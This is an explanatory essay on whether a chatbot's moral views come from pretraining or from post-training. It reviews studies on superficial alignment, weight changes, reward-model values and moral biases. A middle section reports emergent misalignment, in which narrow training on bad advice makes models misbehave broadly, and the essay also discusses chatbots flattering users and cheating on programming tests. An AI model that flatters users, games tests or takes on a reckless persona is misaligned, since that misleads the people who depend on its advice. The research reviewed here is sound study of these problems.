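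Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, defends the comparison in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argues that if humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness consciously, we would have taken this as encouraging news about AI, so the fact that they don't must be at least some reason for concern. This reasoning is sound only if the same kind of cause operates in evolution and AI training, which Pope denies. Mowshowitz has a better reply to the claim that a person's values depend on the learning process and its surroundings. If that is also true of AI, he argues, every new model trained on new data by new methods might acquire different values, which he does not find reassuring.

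Selective breeding may be a closer match for post-training than natural selection is. Breeders choose the animals' surroundings and the traits they reward, and AI developers choose the training data and the scoring. On this view, Belyaev's foxes are a better precedent than wild ones. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make the related claim in *The Selfish Machine* that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, so a conclusion about natural selection may not apply to every process that involves selection.

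*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an online essay, argues for dropping the analogy because evolution produces a type of organism, while a training run produces one particular system, and because better evidence is now available. Similarly, once a war is under way, people don't estimate its casualties from the average of past wars. One commenter replies that the underlying worry never depended on evolution, because if you optimize a complicated system until it scores well, the score alone doesn't tell you how the system achieves it or what it will do in unfamiliar situations. That seems right, and it applies to a chatbot that gives approved answers about lying. But a developer can put the same questions to copies of the chatbot saved before and after it was trained on raters' preferences, and biologists can't make that comparison with our ancestors.

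## The superficial alignment hypothesis

Researchers who compare a model before and after post-training often find surprisingly little change. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They wrote that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (meaning post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

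According to the hypothesis, post-training mostly teaches a base model to reply in the format of an assistant. If pretraining also supplied the model's morals, then a debunker is wrong to blame raters for the chatbot's view of the woman's lie to her sister.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if post-training mainly teaches a format, a small number of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 prompts with responses. They took 750 of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves in the tone of a helpful assistant, and took the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The resulting model, LIMA, had no preference training.

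Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other chatbots on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as that of GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, in 43 percent of cases. Against DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model trained on human feedback, the figure was 65 percent. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

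Very few of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had any moral content. In 13 of them, the prompt was toxic or malicious, and the response refused some or all of the request and explained why. Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80 percent of its responses safe, but only 6 of the 10 responses to prompts with malicious intent. Thirteen refusals could hardly have taught a model what makes a request harmful, so LIMA must have relied largely on distinctions it learned in pretraining.

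### Agreement on the next word

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how post-training changes a model's next-token predictions. They had the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 answer 1,000 questions, always writing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat version had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time.

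Most of the other tokens, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry", affected the style of the answer more than its content. When the answer was a dog breed, the two versions agreed on the breed's name and weight. They disagreed most in the first few words of an answer and less as it went on.

This method can make a moral difference look small, because the base model is given everything the chat version has already written. If the chat version begins its reply to the woman with "You were free to refuse, but", a base model that would have excused the lie on its own can easily predict that criticism comes next. The two versions might differ on one early word and match on the next hundred, even though that word settled the verdict. Lin and colleagues also count refusals and safety disclaimers as style. But when someone asks for help in hurting another person, answering "cannot" is a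 moral decision as well as a matter of tone.

Lin and colleagues then tried replacing post-training with a prompt. They put general instructions and as few as three sample exchanges before each question, without changing the base model's parameters. On a test of qualities including helpfulness, accuracy and safety, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat their post-trained versions. The sample answers were polite and well organised, and ended with safety reminders. So someone still chose how the model should behave, and a debunker would have to ask about the prompt's writer instead of the raters.

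### Counting the changed weights

Other evidence comes from a model's parameters, or weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after preference training or other reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights stayed the same. DPO left 81 percent of the weights unchanged in one 8-billion-parameter model and 95 percent in the 70-billion-parameter version. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. When the researchers repeated DPO training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost exactly the same model.

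The KL penalty does little to explain why so many weights stayed the same. In a controlled comparison, 69.8 percent were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8 percent without it. It mattered much more whether the model trained on responses it was already likely to write. DPO on unfamiliar responses left only about 7 percent of the weights unchanged.

These counts depend heavily on rounding. Developers usually run models in a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that this format can lose a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. In their experiments, about 99 percent of the weights received some signal to change at each training step, yet about 99 percent were the same after rounding. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal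 (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in a more precise 32-bit format. The models performed just as well, but no weights remained unchanged.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a measure better suited to the 16-bit format and still found a clear contrast. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks left 36 to 92 percent of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for supervised fine-tuning. The paper treats the unchanged weights as a side effect of the starting model's strong influence on where training changes the weights. Five runs that began from the same model altered many of the same weights, although they used different data and algorithms.

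Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer a way to predict where those changes will fall. For each weight *θᵢ* they calculate

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln \pi(y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

which measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own responses are to a small change in that weight. They prove that a weight with a low *F* can receive only a weak push from training, as long as the rewards don't vary too much. The calculation uses no rewards, so they could choose weights before training began. In a small model that was learning mathematics, training only the 0.1 percent of weights with the highest *F* produced 85 percent of the usual improvement. Training 5 percent produced almost 99 percent of it, and randomly chosen weights did much worse.

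*F* limits the size of a push but not its direction. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, negating every reward would push the same weights by the same amounts in the opposite direction. This matters to a debunker because, even if pretraining largely determines which weights change, the raters can still determine whether the changes make the chatbot condemn the lie or excuse it.

The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to what else has changed in a model's behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict how much earlier ability a model loses when it learns a new task. In a small image-recognition network, the size of the weight changes explained between 34 and 58 percent of the variation in forgetting, depending on how they measured it. The KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task explained 96 percent, and in language models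 it explained 71 percent. They tested abilities such as common-sense reasoning and programming, so nobody knows whether KL predicts moral side effects equally well.

### The length of the shortest program

Few examples, few changed weights and short prompts are hard to compare with one another. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put all three on one scale by asking how long a computer program has to be to get a good result out of a model. They define a task *T* as a set of possible inputs, the probability of each input and a rule for scoring the outputs. If *θ* is a model's weights and *δ* is a target score, the complexity of the task given the model is

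$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\operatorname{length}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length in bits of the shortest program *P* that reaches the target when it can use the model. Any instructions, training examples or new weights in the program count towards its length, but the model itself doesn't.

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis states that many useful tasks require a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole trade-off between program length and score, rather than setting a limit on how long a "short" program can be.

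No procedure can find the shortest program in general, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper limit on the shortest length. The researchers therefore built many programs and kept the best at each length. They wrote them in Python and did not count its standard tools or libraries toward the length. Some programs contained a prompt, others contained examples to train the model on, and others contained a small set of additional weights. The researchers used the model to compress the prompts and examples. Text that the model predicts well takes few bits to store, so an example adds little to the length if it resembles what the model would have written.

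Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones and additional weights among the longest. Without help, the three base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as 700 words of English, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 percent. A program of 151 kilobytes, nearly 280 times as long, raised it only to 78.4 percent. A little information can therefore bring out most of an ability, while the last few percentage points may require far more.

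The researchers then compared models before and after post-training. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score in mathematics and about 3 megabytes in following instructions. SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed about 6.2 gigabytes for its best mathematics score. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes barely improved any of these scores, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that less than a kilobyte is enough for strong performance.

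They interpret this as post-training making the base model's abilities easier to reach. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean post-training contributed little. A post-trained model needs only a short program partly because its weights already store what it learned in post-training. The researchers also acknowledge that both models' post-training data included the training problems for these two tests, so post-training may have taught some of the abilities it appeared only to make easier to reach. And since every figure is only an upper limit, there may be shorter programs for the base models that nobody has found.

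### Abilities that keep improving

If post-training only unlocked existing abilities, one might expect a model to reach its best performance after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning models from three families on growing numbers of examples, up to 10,000. They measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, instruction-following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy, *P*, grew with the number of examples, *D*, roughly as a power law:

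$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If *b* were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would raise accuracy by a factor of about 1.6. The gains shrink with each added example but do not stop at a thousand examples. The researchers also sorted the models' mistakes by type and found that formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

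They also found a weakness in how Zhou and colleagues had judged LIMA. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The first solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the second solved 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o, another language model, compared their answers, it rated the first copy's better 84 percent of the time and the second's better less than 1 percent of the time, apparently because it gave more weight to a pleasant style than to a correct answer.

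Human raters may be less easily swayed by style, but the result matters for the debunker's epistemic premise. In mathematics, we can catch a judge who rewards style by checking the answer key, but without one it would be much harder to catch a judge who preferred a mistaken but well-written reply to the woman.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that their definition allows for continued improvement, because a higher target score can require a longer program. Their version of the hypothesis meets this objection only because it is weaker than the original. Zhou and colleagues said that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's capabilities, whereas Vergara-Browne and colleagues say only that a short program is enough to reach a high score on many tasks.

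Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial part of post-training from the rest. A language model processes text through many layers, and a final output layer turns the result into a score for each possible next token. They left the inner layers of a Llama 2 base model unchanged and trained only an adjustment to the output layer to match the chat version's predictions as closely as possible. They called what this adjustment could capture superficial, because it can change the model's choice of words but not how the model relates one part of a text to another.

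On standard tests, the adjustment removed unsafe and toxic responses as completely as full post-training did. It captured less of the improvement in other areas, averaging 58 percent in mathematics and 78 percent in truthfulness. In one example, the adjusted model set out a shopping problem step by step, as the chat version did, but got the sum wrong. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly suggests that reasoning abilities may be less superficial than earlier studies implied.

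Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no good reason to call knowledge superficial only when an output layer can capture it. On their scale, changing that layer alone produces programs that are neither short nor accurate. The safety result is still informative, because the adjusted model refused dangerous requests and kept answering ordinary ones, although its inner layers were exactly those of the base model. The base model must therefore have already represented dangerous requests differently from harmless ones, and post-training taught it to refuse the dangerous ones.

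Learning to behave like an assistant doesn't by itself teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. When Chen and colleagues applied LIMA's method to the smaller of their two Llama 2 models, the harmfulness of its responses to such requests rose from 3.84 to 4.63, on a scale where the chat version scored 1. This is probably because the model had become better at following requests, including harmful ones. In the original LIMA experiment, which used a different model and different prompts, 80 percent of responses to sensitive prompts were safe.

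### Cheap changes to values

Apart from the safety tests, nearly all of this research concerns skills and format. If a short program makes a model good at school mathematics, most of the ability was already there. But if a short program gives a model a moral value, an equally short one could give it the opposite value. "Condemn lies told to relatives" and "Excuse lies told to relatives" are about equally long, and a model that can follow one can probably follow the other.

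The definition of task complexity does not favour either one. It requires a scoring rule, which in mathematics comes from the correct answers. For the woman's question, somebody has to decide which verdict earns the points, and the length of the program does not show whether they decided well.

The base model's leanings do affect program length slightly. When a model is used to compress text, an answer it gives with probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits to store. If the base model condemns the lie 99 percent of the time, storing that verdict takes about 0.01 bits, while storing the opposite verdict takes about 6.6. But 6.6 bits is far less than a short sentence contains, so reversing the chatbot's morals on this point would look superficial by any measure of program length.

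The amount of training a change requires is only one of the four measures of depth, and a change that takes little training can still depend completely on whoever chose it. If the base model had no strong leaning, a single bit of feedback from the raters could decide its verdict. The causal premise of the debunking argument would then be true even if the superficial alignment hypothesis were entirely true.

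### Emergent misalignment

A change that takes little training could still be harmless if it affected only, say, what the chatbot says about lies to relatives. But experiments on emergent misalignment show that a change can spread much further. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of bad conduct in one narrow area, and the models then behaved badly in others. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines later models of this kind, trained on bad medical advice, encouragement of extreme sports or risky financial advice. The financial examples, too, made a model misbehave well beyond questions about money.

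Narrow training affects a model's behavior broadly but unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after narrow training. They used activations recorded before that training, which are the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it reads a question. They also varied the training schedule, hoping a model would learn the narrow lesson equally well without the wider damage, but found no convincing case of this. After training, the model's activations had shifted in similar ways on questions from the narrow topic and on unrelated test questions.

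These results support the explanation that narrow training changes which character a model imitates. In pretraining, a base model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including reckless and malicious ones. Training on reckless financial advice can make such advice more likely by making the model imitate a reckless adviser, who would also talk recklessly about other things. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites Wang and colleagues' finding that models contain features that correspond to personas and can control emergent misalignment.

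On this account, a little training on narrow examples can change a model's behavior broadly because pretraining has already taught it many characters. The examples only need to make one of them more prominent, and that character's habits come with it. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well, since the ability to play the character comes from pretraining. But it undermines the comforting reading of the hypothesis, that a change which adds little knowledge can do little moral harm.

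Narrow training also leaves traces in a model's activations when it reads unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes an experiment on 33 narrowly trained models, six of which showed emergent misalignment. The researchers fed random web text to each model before and after its narrow training and averaged the differences in activations over the first five tokens. They then added this average to the trained model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When they asked a model with financial training for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks and doubled returns. An AI agent that could see such results identified the general aim of a model's training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

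The researchers suspect that these traces are a form of overfitting, in which a model learns what all its examples have in common and applies it everywhere. If every example is about risky investments, the model can lower its training error by always leaning towards investments, and nothing in the data penalises this. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the examples removed most of the trace. The researchers therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be a poor guide to broader training, such as the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot.

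This warning limits what a debunker can conclude from emergent misalignment. Preference training usually covers many subjects, so a preference about one may be less likely to spread to all the others. But some preferences appear across subjects. If raters like to hear that they are right, they can reward agreement in answers about cooking, politics and family quarrels, and a model that learns to agree in general would score well on all of them.

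If the woman seemed to want to hear that her lie was fine, a chatbot with this habit might tell her so, even if no rater had seen a question about lying to a sister. Raters would only have needed to make a flattering character slightly more prominent, without teaching the chatbot anything new about lies or flattery. Its judgements about honesty, loyalty and blame could then all have shifted together. The contaminated-tools argument requires this kind of influence. Emergent misalignment makes it more credible that brief training could have this effect, but the experiments used deliberately bad examples, not ordinary raters' choices.

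## Which values come from pretraining and which from post-training

Most developers don't deliberately train chatbots on bad advice, so emergent misalignment doesn't show where an ordinary chatbot gets its values. Researchers can investigate this by keeping one stage of training the same, varying another, and checking whether the model's answers change too.

When two different models still disagree after learning from the same preference data, the cause is probably something earlier. The preference data is probably the cause if two copies of one model disagree after learning from different data. Both results could hold for the same value, so it may be a mistake to ask what percentage of it each stage supplied.

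### The same raters and different base models

Christian and colleagues studied reward models, which developers build from language models. They kept the raters' choices the same and varied the underlying language model. If a reward model's scores depended only on the raters' choices, changing the language model wouldn't affect the scores.

In earlier work, members of the same group used several reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

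The 2026 study extends this to ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, and to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The study measured values using a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their top ten answers, by an average of 3.7 to 2.3, but the Gemma-based models had five communion words and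 no agency words.

A second dictionary covers the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. These results are harder to interpret because only the difference in care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher on both kinds of question, which looks more like a tendency to favor certain words than a view about authority.

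The developers built these reward models from chat versions of Llama and Gemma, so the split might have begun in post-training. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the pretrained versions of one small Llama and one small Gemma, and found the same split already present in the probabilities these base models gave to 82 agency and communion nouns.

They also used the formula for the KL optimum in reverse, to find the reward that would turn one model into another:

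$$r_{1\to 2}(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_1(y)} + c$$

Tokens that neither model would ever write can have extreme ratios, so the researchers weighted each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

$$\frac{\pi_1(y)+\pi_2(y)}{2}\,\ln\frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_1(y)}$$

By this measure, "Freedom" is the word that would have to gain most to turn a small Gemma chat model into a small Llama chat model. "Love" came second to last out of more than 85,000 tokens, just ahead of a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

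To find out how much preference data it would take to remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models. They started from a Llama chat model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma chat model with 2 billion, and used the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed the same. The Gemma-based model's score for "choice" rose and its score for "neighbors" fell, while the Llama-based model's scores for "families" and "marriages" rose.

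They repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. The quantity of data mattered much more than its source, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and they still differed from the Llama-based ones at the largest quantity tested. Reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a striking gap. However, that group used a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too.

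Giving a one-word answer about the greatest thing ever is very different from judging a lie. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, which may have left more of the starting models intact than full training would have. But the result still complicates the debunker's causal premise, because a reward model reflects more than what raters approve of. Pretraining can influence a chatbot both through the reference model that the KL penalty keeps it close to and through the reward model that scores its answers. If two developers hired the same raters but started from different base models, one chatbot might emphasize the woman's right to decide about her own money and the other her relationship with her sister.

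### Moral distinctions inside base models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral concepts in the activations of seven base models and their chat versions. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each of the five moral foundations. For loyalty, for example, they averaged a model's activations at the end of the loyalty scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. The resulting direction in activation space should point towards loyalty if the model represents loyalty as a distinct concept.

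To test the directions, the researchers gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, without showing the models the labels. They measured how far the activations for each post lay along each direction. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, posts with the matching label tended to lie further along. The effect was slight in the weakest cases, where even in the layer that separated the posts best, a randomly chosen post with the label would outrank one from the comparison group only a little more than 55 percent of the time. Because these were base models, the effect was present before any rater or example answer could have had an influence.

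Post-training changed these representations without any consistent pattern. It made care much more distinct in the smaller of two Llama models and sanctity more distinct in a Mistral model, but it made all five foundations less distinct in the smallest Qwen model. In the larger Llama model, their distinctness barely changed. Yu and colleagues describe post-training as selectively rewiring the moral structure that pretraining had built, rather than creating it from nothing.

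The researchers may be right that post-training creates none of the moral concepts, but the rewiring could still matter a great deal. They also pushed the models' activations along each direction during a moral questionnaire and measured how strongly the answers responded to a push of a given relative size. In the Mistral model, the response was about 20 times as strong after post-training as before. In the small Llama model it was more than three times as strong, and in the Qwen models it fell to between a half and a quarter of its earlier strength. Two developers could therefore start with models that have the same moral concepts and produce chatbots whose answers depend on those concepts to very different degrees.

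A base model can also have a concept of cruelty without condemning it, since the concept helps it predict cruel replies as well as kind ones. Yu and colleagues' results therefore suggest that the raters did not supply the chatbot's idea of care or loyalty, but they don't show where its judgment that the woman was wrong to lie came from. Evolution may still have had an indirect influence. Proponents of Moral Foundations Theory link each foundation to a different problem that our ancestors faced. If they are right, natural selection helped shape the categories that base models learned from human writing.

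### Biases that appear in the chatbot

Researchers can also compare the answers of a base model and its chat version, which share the same pretraining. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to four chat models and to 285 people representative of the US population. They found two odd tendencies in the chat models, then compared a base model with its chat version.

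The first tendency is omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed it more strongly than people did. The bias also appeared in choices between helping others and helping oneself. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates their job but helps many people by doing it. The models chose the altruistic option 99.25 percent of the time on average when it meant leaving things as they were, but only about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

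The second tendency is a bias towards answering "no", whatever the question. A chatbot with this bias might say no both when the woman asks "Should I tell my sister the truth?" and when she asks "Should I keep the truth from my sister?" With everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, rewording the question in this way changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7.

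Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chat version showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour in a chatbot.

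This is good evidence that the biases depend on post-training, at least in one model family. A base model that answered almost at random would also show little bias, but Centaur makes that explanation less convincing because it had learned to predict people's choices. However, the chat version of Llama 3.1 had been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so either could have caused the biases.

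It's also doubtful that the bias towards "no" is a moral disposition. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, notes that an answer of "no" combines a verdict, a word and a place in the printed list of options. Huang varied these separately in 1.35 million trials with 20 dilemmas and ten recent models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a bias of 0.91 towards "no", where 1 is the strongest possible. The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this and the option's position for 0.21, and there was no clear pull towards either verdict. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing.

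Huang found the opposite problem in GPT-5.6 Luna. With reasoning turned off, its answers hardly changed when "yes" and "no" swapped meanings, so it would have passed an ordinary test. But when Huang replaced the two words with neutral labels, the model had a pull of 0.42 towards whichever verdict was affirmative. Researchers therefore need to check that they have measured a moral bias before they trace it to a stage of training. Omission bias is a better candidate for a moral bias than a habit of writing "no", because it concerns what the model advises the woman to do.

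Fine-tuning may also amplify tendencies that a base model already has in a weaker form. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a two-step experiment to test whether irrational biases in language models come from pretraining, fine-tuning or chance differences between training runs. They concluded that the biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them. This is compatible with Cheung and colleagues' results if the biases are at first too weak to detect in a base model's answers.

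### Opinions from example responses

Bhatia and colleagues separated the two stages of post-training that the Llama comparison combined. They started from four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned each one, then applied preference optimization, saving copies along the way to see when the model's opinions changed.

The researchers measured a value as a model's average stance on a topic across many responses. They adapted 550 questions from prompts by people in 75 countries, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The models answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each response supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 percent of them.

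For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used two public datasets, WildChat (real conversations between people and a chatbot) and Alpaca (tasks and answers generated by a language model). The choice of dataset had a large effect. On immigration, fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral response by 0.38. The model came within the margin of error of its peak neutrality after only 9 percent of the training steps, or about 69,000 examples. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support for immigration by 0.15.

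The stances in the datasets explain the difference fairly well. Among WildChat conversations on topics like those in the test, 72 percent were neutral, while 67 percent of the comparable Alpaca examples were supportive. The models picked up these opinions about immigration even though the datasets were made to teach models to follow instructions or to study how people use chatbots.

A model that learns from neutral WildChat conversations may mainly learn to avoid certain subjects, so some of this change may not be a change in values. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of these conversations and found that 62 percent contained something like a refusal to take a side, while only 38 percent discussed both sides. If the woman's chatbot replied "As an AI, I can't judge your family decisions", that answer would count as neutral, even if the chatbot might have condemned the lie when pressed.

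### When preference training changes a stance

For preference optimization, Bhatia and colleagues used two standard datasets of about 61,000 pairs each and three methods (PPO, DPO and SimPO). They describe the result as "minimal to no value drift", but not all of their figures fit that description. With one of the datasets, PPO changed the probability of each stance on abortion by no more than 0.05, but on climate change, PPO raised the probability of a supportive response by 0.20 and SimPO raised it by 0.27. The SimPO increase is about 70 percent as large as the shift on immigration that the researchers cite as evidence that fine-tuning strongly shapes values.

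All three methods also reduced neutrality on all three topics in that set of results. Raters may dislike evasive answers, in which case preference training was undoing some of the refusals the model had learned in fine-tuning. Overall, preference training on standard data usually changed stances less than fine-tuning did, but "minimal" understates some of the changes.

The two responses in a standard pair usually express similar values, which may be why training on the raters' choices changed the models' values so little. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. They then ran an experiment very close to the one Street can only imagine, training copies of the same model on opposite labels. The supportive response was always labeled as preferred for one copy, and the opposing response was for the other.

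The table shows results for the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat. Each cell gives the increase in support when supportive responses were preferred, followed by the increase in opposition when opposing responses were preferred.

| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.01 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| DPO | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.53 / 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.57 |
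| SimPO | 0.43 / 0.00 | 0.15 / 0.02 | 0.24 / 0.02 |

Fine-tuning had left the model mostly neutral on abortion, but DPO on fewer than 10,000 preference pairs made it support or oppose abortion, depending almost entirely on the labels. Nothing inherent in preference training prevents it from reversing a moral stance, though whether further training could undo this change is a separate question. The small drifts seen with standard data therefore reflect what raters usually compare, and different comparisons could produce much larger drifts.

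The differences between the methods are harder to interpret. DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so DPO may have changed the model more partly because it took larger steps. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to the KL penalty, but with their β of 0.05, a one-point difference in reward would shift the log-odds by 20 at the optimum, enough to overturn almost any verdict. Unless the reward model barely distinguished the two stances, training must have stopped well short of the optimum. A mostly neutral model rarely takes a side, so PPO had few clear stances to reward.

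PPO doesn't always preserve a model's stances, either. In models fine-tuned on Alpaca, rewarding opposition reportedly raised it by 0.35 on abortion and by 0.54 on economic and social policy. These figures need checking, because the published results for the Llama and Qwen models trained this way match to two decimal places on every topic. Two different models are very unlikely to produce the same 198 numbers, so one set is probably a copying error.

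The researchers' account of β in DPO is also the reverse of the usual one. They write that a smaller β keeps a model closer to the reference model and that a larger one permits more change. The function that DPO minimizes for each pair, with *w* for the preferred response and *l* for the rejected one, is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

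The expression in square brackets is the log-odds shift in favour of the preferred response. If raters choose one kind of response 73 percent of the time, training reaches its optimum when β times this shift equals 1, so a larger β means a smaller shift, as in RLHF. When the labels always favour the same side, as in the synthetic data, the shift has no upper limit. But the pressure to increase it fades once β times the shift is large, which takes a larger shift when β is smaller.

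Bhatia and colleagues report larger drifts with a larger β, and their measurement could be right even though their explanation is wrong. At the start of DPO training, the gradient is proportional to β, so a larger β might produce more change in a short run. Most modern training methods rescale gradients, which should cancel much of this effect. Until someone repeats the experiment with matched learning rates and longer runs, a debunker should measure how far a model's stances moved rather than infer it from β.

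### Approval passed on through examples

Another way to test the later stages is to leave them out. In 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave the base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, using Gemini's normal mixture of examples. The team then compared these models with the released versions, which had also been through stages such as reinforcement learning.

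The tests covered behaviour more than opinion. They measured how often a model chose wrongly in a dilemma about its own conduct, how often it refused harmless requests or complied with harmful ones, and whether it cheated on a programming task. The team also checked responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts for unwanted behaviours. The two kinds of model had very similar results on all of these tests, and the team concluded that pretraining and fine-tuning together seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties.

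The researchers had not expected this, and they warn against applying it to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. But the result agrees with the general pattern in Bhatia and colleagues' work, in much larger models. If the same holds for the chatbot the woman consulted, it would probably have condemned her lie even without any preference training of its own.

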